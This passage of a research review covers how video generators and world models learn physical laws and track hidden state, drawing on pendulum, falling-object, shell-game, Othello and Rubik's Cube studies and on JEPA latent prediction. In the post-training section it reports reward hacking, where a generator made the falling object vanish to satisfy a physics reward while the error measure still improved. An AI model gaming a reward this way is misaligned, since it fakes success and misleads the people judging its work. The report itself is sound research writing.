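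When given 2 seconds of a real swing ending in exactly the same pose, all six generators kept the lamp moving. The team concludes that a generator can reproduce a law and still fail to infer the state the law applies to. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, and a single frame shows only the angle. In training, the lamp always started at rest in its lowest position, so a lamp at rest at 60 degrees was an unfamiliar starting point. From 10 or 20 degrees, all six generators made it swing almost every time.

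The distinction helps with diagnosis because it shows that HunyuanVideo can generate a realistic large swing. But it understates the failure, because a physicist who knows the law of the pendulum doesn't need to watch a lamp swing before predicting that it will fall when released at 60 degrees.

Two other studies suggest that the problem is not specific to lamps. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark, found that video models did worse when the result of one law became the starting point for another, as when an object falls and then hits something. Such clips also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so the lower scores don't prove that it loses track of the state. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of video generators to tell possible events from impossible ones. For a small version of Wan, the probes were right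 about 81% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for probes given only the compressed video that the network takes as input. The network must have computed this information itself, yet generators of this kind still produce impossible events.

### Why the two studies disagree

The balls and the lamps differed in almost every part of the experiment.

| | Kang and colleagues | *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* |
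|---|---|---|
| Generator | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, with small trained add-ons |
| Training clips | 30,000 to 3 million for each motion | 5,206 |
| Input | Three frames | One frame or 2 seconds of video, plus the ceiling's motion throughout |
| Distance outside the training range | Speeds up to 50% above the maximum, or down to zero | Natural periods up to about 8% outside the range |
| Measure of success | Average error in velocity | Whether the motion is closer to the full law than to a simpler approximation |

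The test range probably explains much of this. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test lengths went down to 0.70 and up to 1.76. Because a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, the longest test lamp's period is only about 8% longer than that of the longest training lamp. Some training clips also contained swings beyond 45 degrees, so the large swings were not entirely new. Kang and colleagues' models also did well when the test conditions were close to the training examples.

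Still, the lamp results are hard to explain as pure copying. Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios always gave the shortest lamps a shorter period than any in the training range, and the longest lamps a longer one. A model that imitated its closest training clip would have used the period of the nearest training lamp.

Pretraining also seems to matter. The lamp team trained two small networks from scratch on the same clips. In familiar conditions, their error was about half of Wan's, and they also reproduced the longer period after seeing 2 seconds of motion. But they could not keep the lamp's shape when it started at 45 or 60 degrees, and they gave the shortest and longest lamps a period outside the training range in fewer than half the tests. When shown three lamps, they merged them into one in the middle, where every training clip had placed the lamp. All six pretrained generators kept the lamps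 separate. This suggests that pretraining on a huge variety of video helps, a form of scale that Kang and colleagues' main experiments left out.

Kang and colleagues tried one pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, which they trained further on videos of constant-speed balls. Its error in unfamiliar conditions was 0.908, higher than that of their own models. However, its error in familiar conditions was 0.051, several times that of a model trained from scratch, so it hadn't learned even the training range well. Stable Video Diffusion is also older than the generators in the lamp study. The result shows that pretraining doesn't guarantee extrapolation, but a single test is weak evidence that pretraining doesn't help. Size alone doesn't explain which pretrained generators succeed either, since Cosmos3-Nano, with 16 billion parameters, failed the single-frame test that the 14-billion-parameter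 version of Wan mostly passed.

The inputs may also explain some of the difference. After the first window, the lamp generators always had 2 seconds of their own video to continue from, and the ceiling's motion kept supplying new information. The ball models generated 29 frames from three. But adding numbers to the input is not enough by itself. When Kang and colleagues added the balls' initial state as numbers, the error in unfamiliar conditions rose slightly, and when they added it as text, the error rose considerably. The lamp generators also received the pendulum's length as a number, but they mostly made little use of it and derived the period from the picture.

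Finally, the two teams mean different things by learning a law. Kang and colleagues expect a model that has learned a law to predict accurately in any conditions. The lamp team tests whether the motion is closer to the full equation than to a simpler one, so a generator can pass while reproducing only 60% of the lengthening of the period. By a similar standard, a model that showed a ball moving at 4.6 would pass, because 4.6 is closer to the correct speed of 5 than to 4, the fastest speed in training. By Kang and colleagues' definition, a generator that leaves a lamp hanging at 60 degrees has not learned the law.

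In an extension of the lamp study, Wan also failed in a way that fits the ball results. The team trained it on a block that rocks back and forth and loses speed each time it hits the floor. The generated block rocked realistically between impacts but lost at most 31% of the speed it should have lost. The rocking is visible in every frame, whereas an impact lasts an instant and contributes very little to the training objective.

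A direct test would be to train the same pretrained generators on Kang and colleagues' ball videos, or to test them on lamps several times longer than any in training. Until someone does this, it seems most plausible that pretrained video models can learn a law well enough to extend it a short way beyond their examples. It is unknown how far they can extend it, or whether that distance grows with scale.

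### Post-training on falling objects

If a pretrained generator already contains much of the necessary knowledge, a small amount of further training, called post-training, might bring it out. Post-training doesn't change the model's design and costs far less than training a larger model. One example is the small add-on that partly corrected the slow falls in Wan's videos.

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained the open generator Open-Sora on simulated clips of objects falling onto the ground or onto other objects, then tested it on 361 videos of real drops. The average distance between the generated object and the real one fell from 0.175 to 0.076, compared with 0.138 for the best of the other seven generators. Increasing the number of training clips from about 5,000 to 20,000 brought no further benefit. The same training worked much less well on a network with random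 initial weights, so the improvement depended heavily on Open-Sora's earlier training on ordinary video.

In a second stage, the team rewarded the generator for matching the simulated motion more closely, which lowered the error on real drops to 0.067. But the improvement did not carry over fully to new conditions. The training objects fell from heights of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, at distances of 1 to 3 metres from the camera. When the team increased the height, the distance or both, the average error in fall time doubled from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, a large error for falls that last less than a second.

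The generator also failed to represent uncertainty correctly. A small object near the camera can look exactly like a larger one that is further away and higher up, but the higher object takes longer to fall. A good simulator should therefore produce a range of falling times from such a picture, each with the right probability. The team generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. The individual falls they examined were consistent with a possible height and distance, but the distribution of times was wrong for all 50 pictures. This would matter to a planner that relies on the probability of each outcome.

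Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, used a reward that a program can calculate from the generated clip without a human judge. They also started with Open-Sora, and first trained it on 50,000 simulated clips of falls, throws and objects sliding on ramps. All these motions have constant acceleration, so the velocity should change by the same amount in every interval:

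v(t+1) − 2v(t) + v(t−1) = 0

The program estimates velocities from the movement of pixels between frames and penalises any departure from zero. The simplest way to satisfy this rule is for nothing to move. When the team used the rule alone, the generator learned to make the object disappear, an example of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a reward without doing the intended task. The average error in acceleration fell by 24%, so that measure alone would have made the method look successful. To prevent this, the team added a second reward for keeping the object's appearance similar to that in a simulated clip. The error in acceleration then fell by only 8%, but the objects stayed in view.

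The two rewards together improved five measures by a modest average of 9.75% in familiar conditions and 8.6% in unfamiliar ones, such as faster throws and steeper ramps. Even with the rewards, errors in unfamiliar conditions were larger than errors in familiar conditions had been without them. Velocity error in unfamiliar conditions, for example, fell from 0.423 to 0.382, but it had been only 0.279 in familiar conditions before the rewards. Any value of gravity also satisfies the constant-acceleration rule, so the rule alone cannot correct a ball that falls as slowly as it would on the Moon.

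### Choosing the most plausible clip

A generator produces a different clip each time it starts from new random noise, and some clips have better physics than others. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, generate 16 clips and use V-JEPA 2 to select one, without any further training. From a few frames of each clip, V-JEPA 2 predicts a latent summary of the frames that follow. The method compares this prediction with the summary of the frames actually generated and picks the clip with the smallest difference.

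On the original Physics-IQ benchmark, this raised Sora 2's score from 42.3 to 46.4 and Wan 2.2's from 38.3 to 44.4. MAGI-1, when given 3 seconds of video, improved from 55.2 to 60.3. Also steering the denoising process towards clips that V-JEPA 2 can predict well raised MAGI-1's score to 62.0, but steering without selection had no benefit. Choosing clips with vision-language models instead changed the scores very little or lowered them.

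These gains show that the generators can already produce better physics than they usually do, so some of their errors come from how people sample from them. The size of the gains is harder to interpret, because Physics-IQ scores clips by how closely they resemble a particular film, and more than half of its test videos have faults. Sora 2's 4-point gain is also small compared with the 30-point difference between its scores in October 2025 and April 2026. When people compared MAGI-1's clips made with and without the method, they preferred the physics of those made with it in 55% of the cases where they had a preference.

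MAGI-1's scores also fit the distinction between law and state. It scored 29.8 when given a single frame, about half its score when given 3 seconds of video. Part of this difference is unavoidable when an object is already moving, because its velocity is part of the state that a single frame doesn't show.

Selection takes 16 times as much computing as generating one clip, and adding steering raises this to about 80 times. It can also make a clip less faithful to its prompt, because V-JEPA 2 doesn't take the text as input. In a test with text prompts, the share of MAGI-1's clips with consistent physics rose from 25% to 33%, while the share that followed the prompt fell from 54% to 45%. The method also depends on what V-JEPA 2 has learned, which according to Yuan and colleagues includes little about weight or friction. Selection can't produce a correct clip if none of the 16 shows the lamp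 falling from 60 degrees.

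## Keeping track of what is out of sight

A second frame is enough to show how fast a lamp is swinging, but other facts stay hidden for much longer. In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that different states of the world can produce indistinguishable video. In the shell game, every frame after the ball disappears looks the same wherever the ball is, so a model has to remember where the ball started and follow it through each swap.

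*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the state of a system as a summary of its past that is enough to predict its future. If we know the state and any later inputs, we don't need to know how the system got there. In the shell game, the only hidden part of the state is which cup holds the ball. A model that stores this fact and updates it after every swap can discard the rest of the video.

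A model that stores what it saw but never updates it will still be wrong about things that change out of view. *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* describes a test, WRBench, in which a cat jumps onto a bed while the camera is pointed away. The cat should be on the bed when the camera returns, but a model that perfectly replayed its last view of the room would show it on the floor. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) similarly tests whether processes continue while they are out of view. Current models have trouble even storing what they saw. In *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?*, Ma (2026) used 360-degree videos to check what was happening outside a model's view and found that consistency fell significantly once objects left it.

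### Why the order of swaps matters

Some hidden states are easy to track. If somebody keeps flipping a light switch, the light's final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so a network can count the flips in any order. Swaps are harder to track because their order matters. Suppose a ball is in position 1. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3, but the same swaps in the opposite order leave it in position 2.

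*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) examines what networks can track. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. Earlier work had shown that such a network can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Tracking five objects through any number of swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the five objects through sequences of every length.

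State-space models, such as Mamba, seemed to offer a way round this limit. They carry a memory h from one step to the next and update it with each input x:

h[t] = A[t]·h[t−1] + B[t]·x[t]

In Mamba the matrix A is diagonal, so each number in the memory is multiplied by its own factor. Multiplying by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2, which gives some intuition for why such a memory has trouble with swaps, whose order matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba has much the same limit as a transformer, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*. An ordinary recurrent network (RNN) applies a nonlinear function at every update, and a single layer can track the swaps for as long as they continue.

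These proofs have two limits. First, they concern sequences of unlimited length, and a deeper network can handle longer sequences. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so it needs only 4 rounds for 16 swaps and 10 for about 1,000. Second, the hardness result requires at least five objects. Circuits of fixed depth can track three or four, so the proofs don't show that a transformer must fail at a shell game with three cups.

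### What networks learn in practice

Training may fail to find a solution that a network can represent. Merrill and colleagues trained several designs on sequences of operations and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90% accuracy. On a problem equivalent to the hard case with five objects, transformers and state-space models needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while an RNN needed only one, as the theory predicts. But the transformers and state-space models also needed more layers for longer sequences on an easier problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether these networks were unable to represent the solution or training failed to find it.

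RNNs are much better at this, but large models don't use them because they are slow to train on modern chips. An RNN has to finish one step before it starts the next, whereas a transformer can process a whole training sequence at once. This parallelism made transformers easy to scale, but it also limits their tracking. As a compromise, Merrill and colleagues built a state-space model in which the input determines the whole matrix A instead of only its diagonal. The model learned the hard problem with one layer and could still be trained in parallel. They left open whether it would work in a large language model.

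A transformer can also gain extra steps by writing down intermediate results. If it writes "the ball is now under cup 2", that sentence becomes part of its input, and it can work out the next swap from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states if it is allowed to write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input.

Recent commercial models track hidden objects much better when they can reason in text before answering. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested them on videos of five cup swaps, where guessing scores 33%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 30% when it had to answer directly and 84% when it could reason first. In games with 50 swaps, each shown as a single image, reasoning raised its score from 35% to 97%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% on the five-swap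 videos with reasoning, but only 40% on the 50-swap games.

Some of the remaining errors are probably in perception rather than tracking. GPT-6 Sol scored 78% on cup videos with 16 swaps, lower than its score on games with 50 swaps shown in clear images. Cohen and Mooney (2026) similarly found in *MET-Bench* that models track objects much better from text than from images, and attributed most of the gap to poor visual reasoning.

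### Othello boards and New York streets

The best-known evidence that a transformer can learn hidden state is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but nearly all the moves the network predicted were legal. Small nonlinear probes could decode the contents of the squares from its activations with an error rate of about 2%. When the team edited the activations to change the colour of a tile, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so the network was using the information the probes had decoded.

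Linear probes had failed in that study, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well when trained to classify whether a tile belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues argued that the network computes the board using many narrow rules rather than one general procedure. Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that such networks tend to confuse boards that have the same legal moves, which fits that view.

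*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already found a similar problem in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always produced valid directions, and a probe could usually read the taxi's current location from their activations.

The team then tested whether the models had a coherent map. Two routes that reach the same junction, on the way to the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations. If a model accepts "turn left, then go straight" after one route but rejects it after the other, it isn't treating the junction as one place. A model should also distinguish between junctions that allow different continuations. The inductive bias probe applies the same two requirements to a network's predictions after fine-tuning. A model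 trained on the shortest routes passed the test for routes to the same junction only about a tenth of the time. The map that the team reconstructed from its directions included streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others.

Because the model lacked a good map, it often failed to recover from detours. When the team forced it to take a different legal turn 1% of the time, the share of journeys that reached their destination fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

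Training on random walks through the city helped a great deal. The resulting model passed the same-junction test about half the time, almost always told different junctions apart, and coped much better with detours. Shortest routes show only direct trips, while random walks reach each junction from many directions and leave it in many others. The random-walk model also had far more training data, but for this fault the kind of data probably mattered more than the amount. A model trained on a third dataset of slightly altered shortest routes, with more than ten times as much text as the original, did about as badly as the first.

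### A Rubik's Cube with three hidden faces

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how hidden-state tracking in video models improves with scale. The test uses a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has 24 stickers. A fixed camera shows three faces, or 12 stickers. Each video starts from a solved cube, and the prompt lists nine turns. Stickers move out of view and reappear elsewhere, but the starting position and the turns determine where every sticker should be.

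The team trained diffusion transformers of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos, using each video once. There are about 46 billion possible sequences of nine turns, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The main measure, frame accuracy, is the share of post-turn frames in which all 12 visible stickers have the right colour.

After a little training, the models drew convincing cubes with the wrong colours. By the ninth turn, an early version was usually carrying out the instructions on a cube that was already wrong. It turned the correct face the correct way in 80.6% of ninth turns, but had all the visible stickers right after only 0.3% of them.

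More training improved accuracy, and so did larger models when they had enough compute. With about 0.1 PF-days of training (one PF-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs), the 70-million-parameter model reached a frame accuracy of 44.6% and the 1-billion-parameter model only 0.3%. After 3.14 PF-days, the larger model reached 83.7%. As with the robot-pushing task, a researcher with little compute would have wrongly concluded that larger models perform worse. Adding data without enlarging the model eventually brought little benefit. Increasing the training set of the 120-million-parameter model from 5 million to 8 million videos raised its accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.3%.

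Accuracy also falls steeply within each video, which the averages don't show. After 5 million videos, the 1-billion model averaged 71%, but only 10% of its frames were right after the ninth turn. When Guo and colleagues replaced the model's own earlier frames with correct ones, that figure rose to 45%. Accumulated drawing errors therefore cause much of the decline, but not all of it, since the model still got the ninth turn wrong more than half the time when the earlier frames were correct.

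The compute needed to solve the task is hard to estimate. A power law fitted to the middle third of the team's best results predicts that 98% frame accuracy would take about 420,000 PF-days, while one fitted to the final third predicts about 24. Accuracy was improving faster towards the end, which is encouraging for the scale view, but Guo and colleagues rightly treat both numbers as illustrations rather than budgets.

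### When lower loss means worse tracking

The training loss was a poor guide to which model tracked the cube best. After 1.5 million videos, the 1-billion model had a lower loss than the 70-million one, but its frame accuracy was 3.7%, compared with the smaller model's 41.0%. This is probably partly because the loss averages over the whole picture, as with the *Bleeding Edge* models. The team also measures the loss with correct earlier frames as input, so it doesn't include the effect of a model's own mistakes. Within a single model, though, a lower loss usually went with better tracking.

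The comparison may be a little unfair to the large models. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, on a 35-million-parameter model and then used it for every size. Larger networks often need a lower rate, so a better-tuned 1-billion-parameter model might have overtaken the small one sooner.

The team also compared designs, all with about 95 million parameters, after 1 million training videos. Some generated one compressed frame at a time, some four at a time, and others the whole video at once. The table shows their frame accuracy.

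| Shape of network | One frame at a time | Four at a time | Whole video at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 narrow layers | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 14 medium layers | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 wide layers | 37.2% | 25.1% | 0.8% |

Two things may explain why this appears to conflict with the theory that tracking needs depth. Nine turns is a short sequence, and a model that generates one frame at a time gains extra steps, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. All these networks were also early in training, so the table may show which designs learn fastest rather than which would eventually do best. When the team later scaled up the models that generate the whole video at once, none ever got all nine turns right in any test video.

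In a further experiment, the team showed all six faces of the cube, which doubled the number of stickers the model had to get right. The frame accuracy of a 270-million-parameter model that generated four frames at a time still rose from 34.7% to 93.4%. A matching model that generated the whole video at once improved only from 27.9% to 42.9%. This difference makes sense if the model uses the frames it has already generated as notes, since notes are much more useful when they record the whole state. But showing six faces also changes what the model has to draw, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory.

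The other experiment used no pictures. Transformers with only 2.8 million parameters received the colours of the 12 visible stickers as data and predicted those colours after each of 20 turns. One that predicted all 20 results together predicted the final position perfectly in 99.9% of tests, using thousands of times less compute than the best video model. Transformers can therefore easily learn to track hidden stickers over 20 turns, and the difficulty comes from having to learn this through video.

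### Teaching the network about stickers

Guo and colleagues found their strongest evidence for a change of design by combining the two approaches. They trained a 20-million-parameter video model to predict the colours of all 24 stickers, including the hidden ones, before generating each compressed frame, and to use its own predictions to help draw the frame. During training, they compared these predictions with the true colours from the simulator and added the error to the loss. At test time, the model received no information from the simulator.

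With the same 3 million videos, this raised frame accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3%. A video-only model of 550 million parameters needed 1.33 PF-days of compute to reach 67.1%, about thirty times the 0.0445 PF-days the small model used. Feeding back the predictions for only the 12 visible stickers was enough, as long as the training labels covered all 24.

The obvious objection is that people designed the labels. Guo and colleagues knew that 24 colours completely describe the cube, and a simulator automatically supplied the correct colours for every frame. Nobody has an equivalent list for a kitchen or a busy street. The team acknowledges that its sticker representation may not carry over to other cases, and hopes that future models will learn suitable representations themselves. The labels also gave the small model information that the videos don't show directly, so the comparison is not purely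 between design and compute. Because the team tried this only at 20 million parameters, it is unclear whether the advantage would persist in a model already large enough to track the cube from video alone.

*StateCraft* (2026) applies a similar idea outside puzzles by having a language model keep a written record of the state while a video model draws it. In one test, the video model received information about which room it was in and whether the light was on, including after off-screen changes. A classifier's score for whether the generated lighting was correct rose from 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.864. The video model can therefore draw a hidden change when told about it, which is easier than working it out. People must also define in advance what the record contains for each environment.

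### Which kinds of memory last beyond the training length

The cube videos all had nine turns, so they could not show whether a model had learned a rule it could apply indefinitely. Shell games make this easy to test, because researchers can train a model on short games and test it on long ones. Shin, Hong and colleagues took this approach with action-conditioned video models in *Can Video World Models Track Unobserved World States?* (August 2026). Ye and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model that answers questions about videos but doesn't generate video.

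Qwen3.5-4B already has 24 layers with a fixed-size memory and 8 attention layers that can access earlier frames. In a standard attention layer, the stored record of a frame comes from the layer's input. If a layer computes where the ball is after one swap, only a deeper layer can use that result to compute where it is after the next. Ye and colleagues took the record from the layer's output instead. Each layer can then use its own earlier results, so the number of updates grows with the length of the video instead of being limited by the number of layers.

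Every version was trained on videos with up to 8 swaps and on games of up to 30 swaps shown as images, with a label for the ball's position after each short group of frames. The table shows accuracy on three tests with three cups, where guessing scores 33%.

| Memory added to the model | 10 swaps, images | 16 swaps, video | 50 swaps, images | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 91.6% | 37% | 38% | 1.0 |
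| Running the whole model twice | 57.4% | 31% | 42% | 1.8 |
| Fixed-size memory that can reverse signs | 98.8% | 30% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Memory tokens passed between frame groups | 69.6% | 35% | 34% | 6.8 |
| Attention to each layer's own past output | 99.6% | 91% | 99% | 2.5 |

Only the last design kept working in the longer games. With 100 swaps, more than three times as many as in the longest training game, it scored 84%. With five cups and up to three balls, it scored at least 87% after 50 swaps, while ordinary fine-tuning scored between 20% and 44%.

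Swapping two things reverses the sign of the difference between them. The original fixed-size memory can shrink a value but not reverse its sign. The memory that can reverse signs makes swaps possible in principle, and a model using it learned the ten-swap games. But it did not learn a rule that still worked for 50 swaps, so being able to represent the right rule was not enough to learn it.

Probes showed that in the ordinary model, the ball's position first became readable one attention layer deeper for every two or so swaps, so the model ran out of layers after about ten. Ye and colleagues attribute this limit to fixed depth, which is right for the method the model learned. But eight layers that combined swaps in pairs could in principle handle up to 256 swaps, so training had found a less efficient method. In the recurrent version, the position was readable after the fourth attention layer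 throughout games of 100 swaps. When the team copied the memory from one game into another, 98% of the later answers switched to match the game the memory came from, so the model was relying on that memory.

Ye and colleagues conclude that such models are limited by a lack of updates over time, not a lack of data. Their evidence supports this for a model of this size, since the ordinary version's training included games of 30 swaps and it still did little better than chance on them, but they did not test larger models. Their design also depended on labels as much as the cube model did. Without a label for the ball's position after each group of frames, it scored no better than guessing, even on five swaps. The ordinary model had the same labels, so the comparison of memory designs is fair, but the result doesn't show that a recurrent model would learn a hidden state from unlabelled video.

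The recurrent design learned its rule suddenly. Its accuracy on 50 swaps rose from 35% after 1,000 training steps to 86% after 1,500 and 99% after 2,500, so anyone who had stopped after 1,000 steps would have rejected the design.

Very short cup-swapping games cannot show which memory design is better. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) tested three designs on a robot that had to find a block after a person swapped two cups once. Each design succeeded 17 or 18 times. The recurrent memory had an advantage only in other tasks, where the robot had to keep evidence for longer or revise it. A few swaps between neighbouring cups also leave the ball close to where it started, so a model can beat chance without tracking the swaps. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore compares its models with a guess based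 only on the starting cup and the number of swaps.

### Remembering details as well as the latest state

A model's memory can update well but still lose information about the past. Ye and colleagues trained their recurrent model on general questions about videos. It beat the ordinary version by up to 5.8 percentage points on some questions about the result of an action, but scored 7.7 points lower on the order of events and 1.8 points lower overall.

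*HLA-WM* (2026) reports the same problem in video generators with a compact recurrent memory, which forget distant scenes during long rollouts. If a camera leaves a room and comes back much later, the memory has to retain the room's appearance through every update in between. The paper proposes keeping a series of old memory states and using the camera's position to choose which ones to consult, which requires no further training.

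Storing every past frame avoids this kind of forgetting, but *WorldTrace* (2026) found that a generator can no longer reliably look up its stored frames once a rollout runs beyond the training length. The frames are still in memory, and the fault lies in the design, which labels each one with a code for its position in the sequence. These codes eventually go beyond the range that the network saw in training. Giving stored frames codes within that range improved recall by 32.6% over a memory of the same size that kept only recent frames, again without retraining.

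Even a model with a good memory needs training that rewards using it. *PokéWorld* (Hwang, Shin and Park, 2026) studies a video model of the game *Pokémon Emerald*, in which a choice made hours earlier can determine whether a story event should happen. Standard training failed on this kind of long-range logic. The paper's method carries the model's state through whole playthroughs during training, which rewards keeping facts from the distant past. It then has the model continue from pairs of histories that require different outcomes. A model that ignored the past would continue both histories the same way and get at least one of them wrong.

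## Predicting pixels or predicting learned representations

The *PokéWorld* method improved memory by changing the training objective. LeCun's proposal to predict latent representations would change the objective more fundamentally, and the case for it is separate from his criticisms of tokens and planning.

### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

LeCun assumes that much of a video is detail that nobody could predict. He argues that a network trained to predict pixels must use some of its capacity on that detail, because every wrong pixel counts as an error. A network that predicts learned features can leave the detail out, which frees capacity for things that behave more regularly. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (Bardes, Garrido and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun co-authored, makes much the same case.

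Quanta Magazine (2025) illustrates the idea with a street where leaves flutter while cars drive past. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, trees cover 30% of the frame, and each leaf pixel varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 0.1. A network that minimises squared error can do no better than predict each leaf pixel's average, which leaves an error of 0.1² = 0.01 per leaf pixel, or 0.003 averaged over the frame. If a car covers 1% of the frame and is 0.3 brighter than the road, leaving it out of the prediction adds only 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009.

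But the network cannot reduce the 0.003, and predicting an average takes few parameters. The claim about wasted capacity is more convincing for detail that is predictable but unimportant, such as the pattern of paving stones, because a network can keep lowering its error by learning more of that detail. It is also more convincing for diffusion models, which have to generate one sharp arrangement of leaves instead of a blurred average.

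Most modern video generators predict compressed codes rather than raw pixels, but this isn't latent prediction in LeCun's sense. Engineers train the compression so that a decoder can restore the picture, which means the codes have to keep details such as leaves. A JEPA has no such requirement, so its features can omit them.

Generators may still form abstract features, since drawing a bouncing ball convincingly requires information about where it is going. The probes that Esmati and colleagues trained on Wan support this. Latent prediction may also discard too much, because it favours features that are easy to predict, which are not always the ones that matter physically. For example, the direction a ball bounces off a kerb is hard to predict, but a robot needs this information to catch the ball.

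### How V-JEPA avoids a useless solution

V-JEPA, the video version of JEPA, learns from 16-frame clips that last about 3 seconds. Each token is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels spanning two frames. Bardes and colleagues hide about 90% of the patches, covering the same areas in every frame so that the network can't fill a gap by copying from a neighbouring frame. An encoder turns the visible patches into features. A smaller network, the predictor, uses these features and the positions of the hidden patches to predict the hidden patches' features.

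In the simplest version, the same encoder E would also produce the targets. If x is the visible part of the clip, y is the hidden part and Δ is its position, training would minimise

|P(E(x), Δ) − E(y)|

The encoder could reduce this error to zero by producing the same numbers for every video, but the features would then be useless. This is called collapse. Pixel prediction doesn't have this problem, because the network can't change the pixels it has to predict.

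V-JEPA therefore takes its targets from a second encoder, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. Each training step replaces the second encoder's parameters, θ̄, with αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ, where θ is the first encoder's parameters and α is close to 1. Training never adjusts the second encoder directly to reduce the error, so it can't lower the error by directly making the targets easier to predict.

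Bardes and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why this should work. The prediction with the smallest average absolute error is the median of the possible targets, given what the visible patches show. If the predictor is always close to that median, the encoder can reduce the remaining error only by capturing more information about the video, which narrows the range of possible targets. The slow average is meant to give the predictor time to stay close to the median. But a constant output would still have zero error, so the method makes collapse less likely without ruling it out.

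Bardes and colleagues trained the same 24-layer transformer on the same 2 million videos, once to predict pixels and once to predict features. They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its output. Predicting features raised accuracy from 68.6% to 73.7% on Kinetics-400, a set of videos of human actions that are often recognisable from the objects in view. On Something-Something v2, where the classes depend on motion, it made almost no difference (66.0% for pixels and 66.2% for features). In this unusually well-matched comparison, predicting features helped mostly with appearance, although neither test measures physics.

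### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

The best-known evidence that latent prediction teaches physics comes from a method psychologists use with infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of matched videos. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out again in one video but never reappear in the other. V-JEPA predicted the features of the next frames from the preceding ones. The paper defined "surprise" as the error between these predictions and the features of the actual frames, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average surprise.

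V-JEPA correctly identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab, compared with 50% for guessing. VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video, which had to give their answers in words.

Scale had a modest effect. Larger V-JEPA models tended to do better, but one with 115 million parameters still scored over 85% on IntPhys. A model trained on just 128 hours of video, repeated to keep the total amount of training the same, scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys. The kind of video mattered more. Models trained on tutorials did best, while those trained only on short clips of hand movements scored close to chance.

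The 98% is less impressive than it looks. V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property. They did this for every model, though, and V-JEPA stayed above chance when they fixed the number. The differences in surprise were also tiny. In the IntPhys videos about disappearing objects, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller gap than the typical variation between videos. The method therefore depends heavily on having a matched video for comparison.

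The comparison with VideoMAEv2 doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either, because the two encoders learned from different videos. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that pixel predictors and language models might still be able to learn intuitive physics.

### Physics inside a pixel-trained encoder

A pixel predictor's error could also be a poor guide to what its encoder has learned, since the error includes every mistake about texture and lighting. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examined encoders directly, training probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones.

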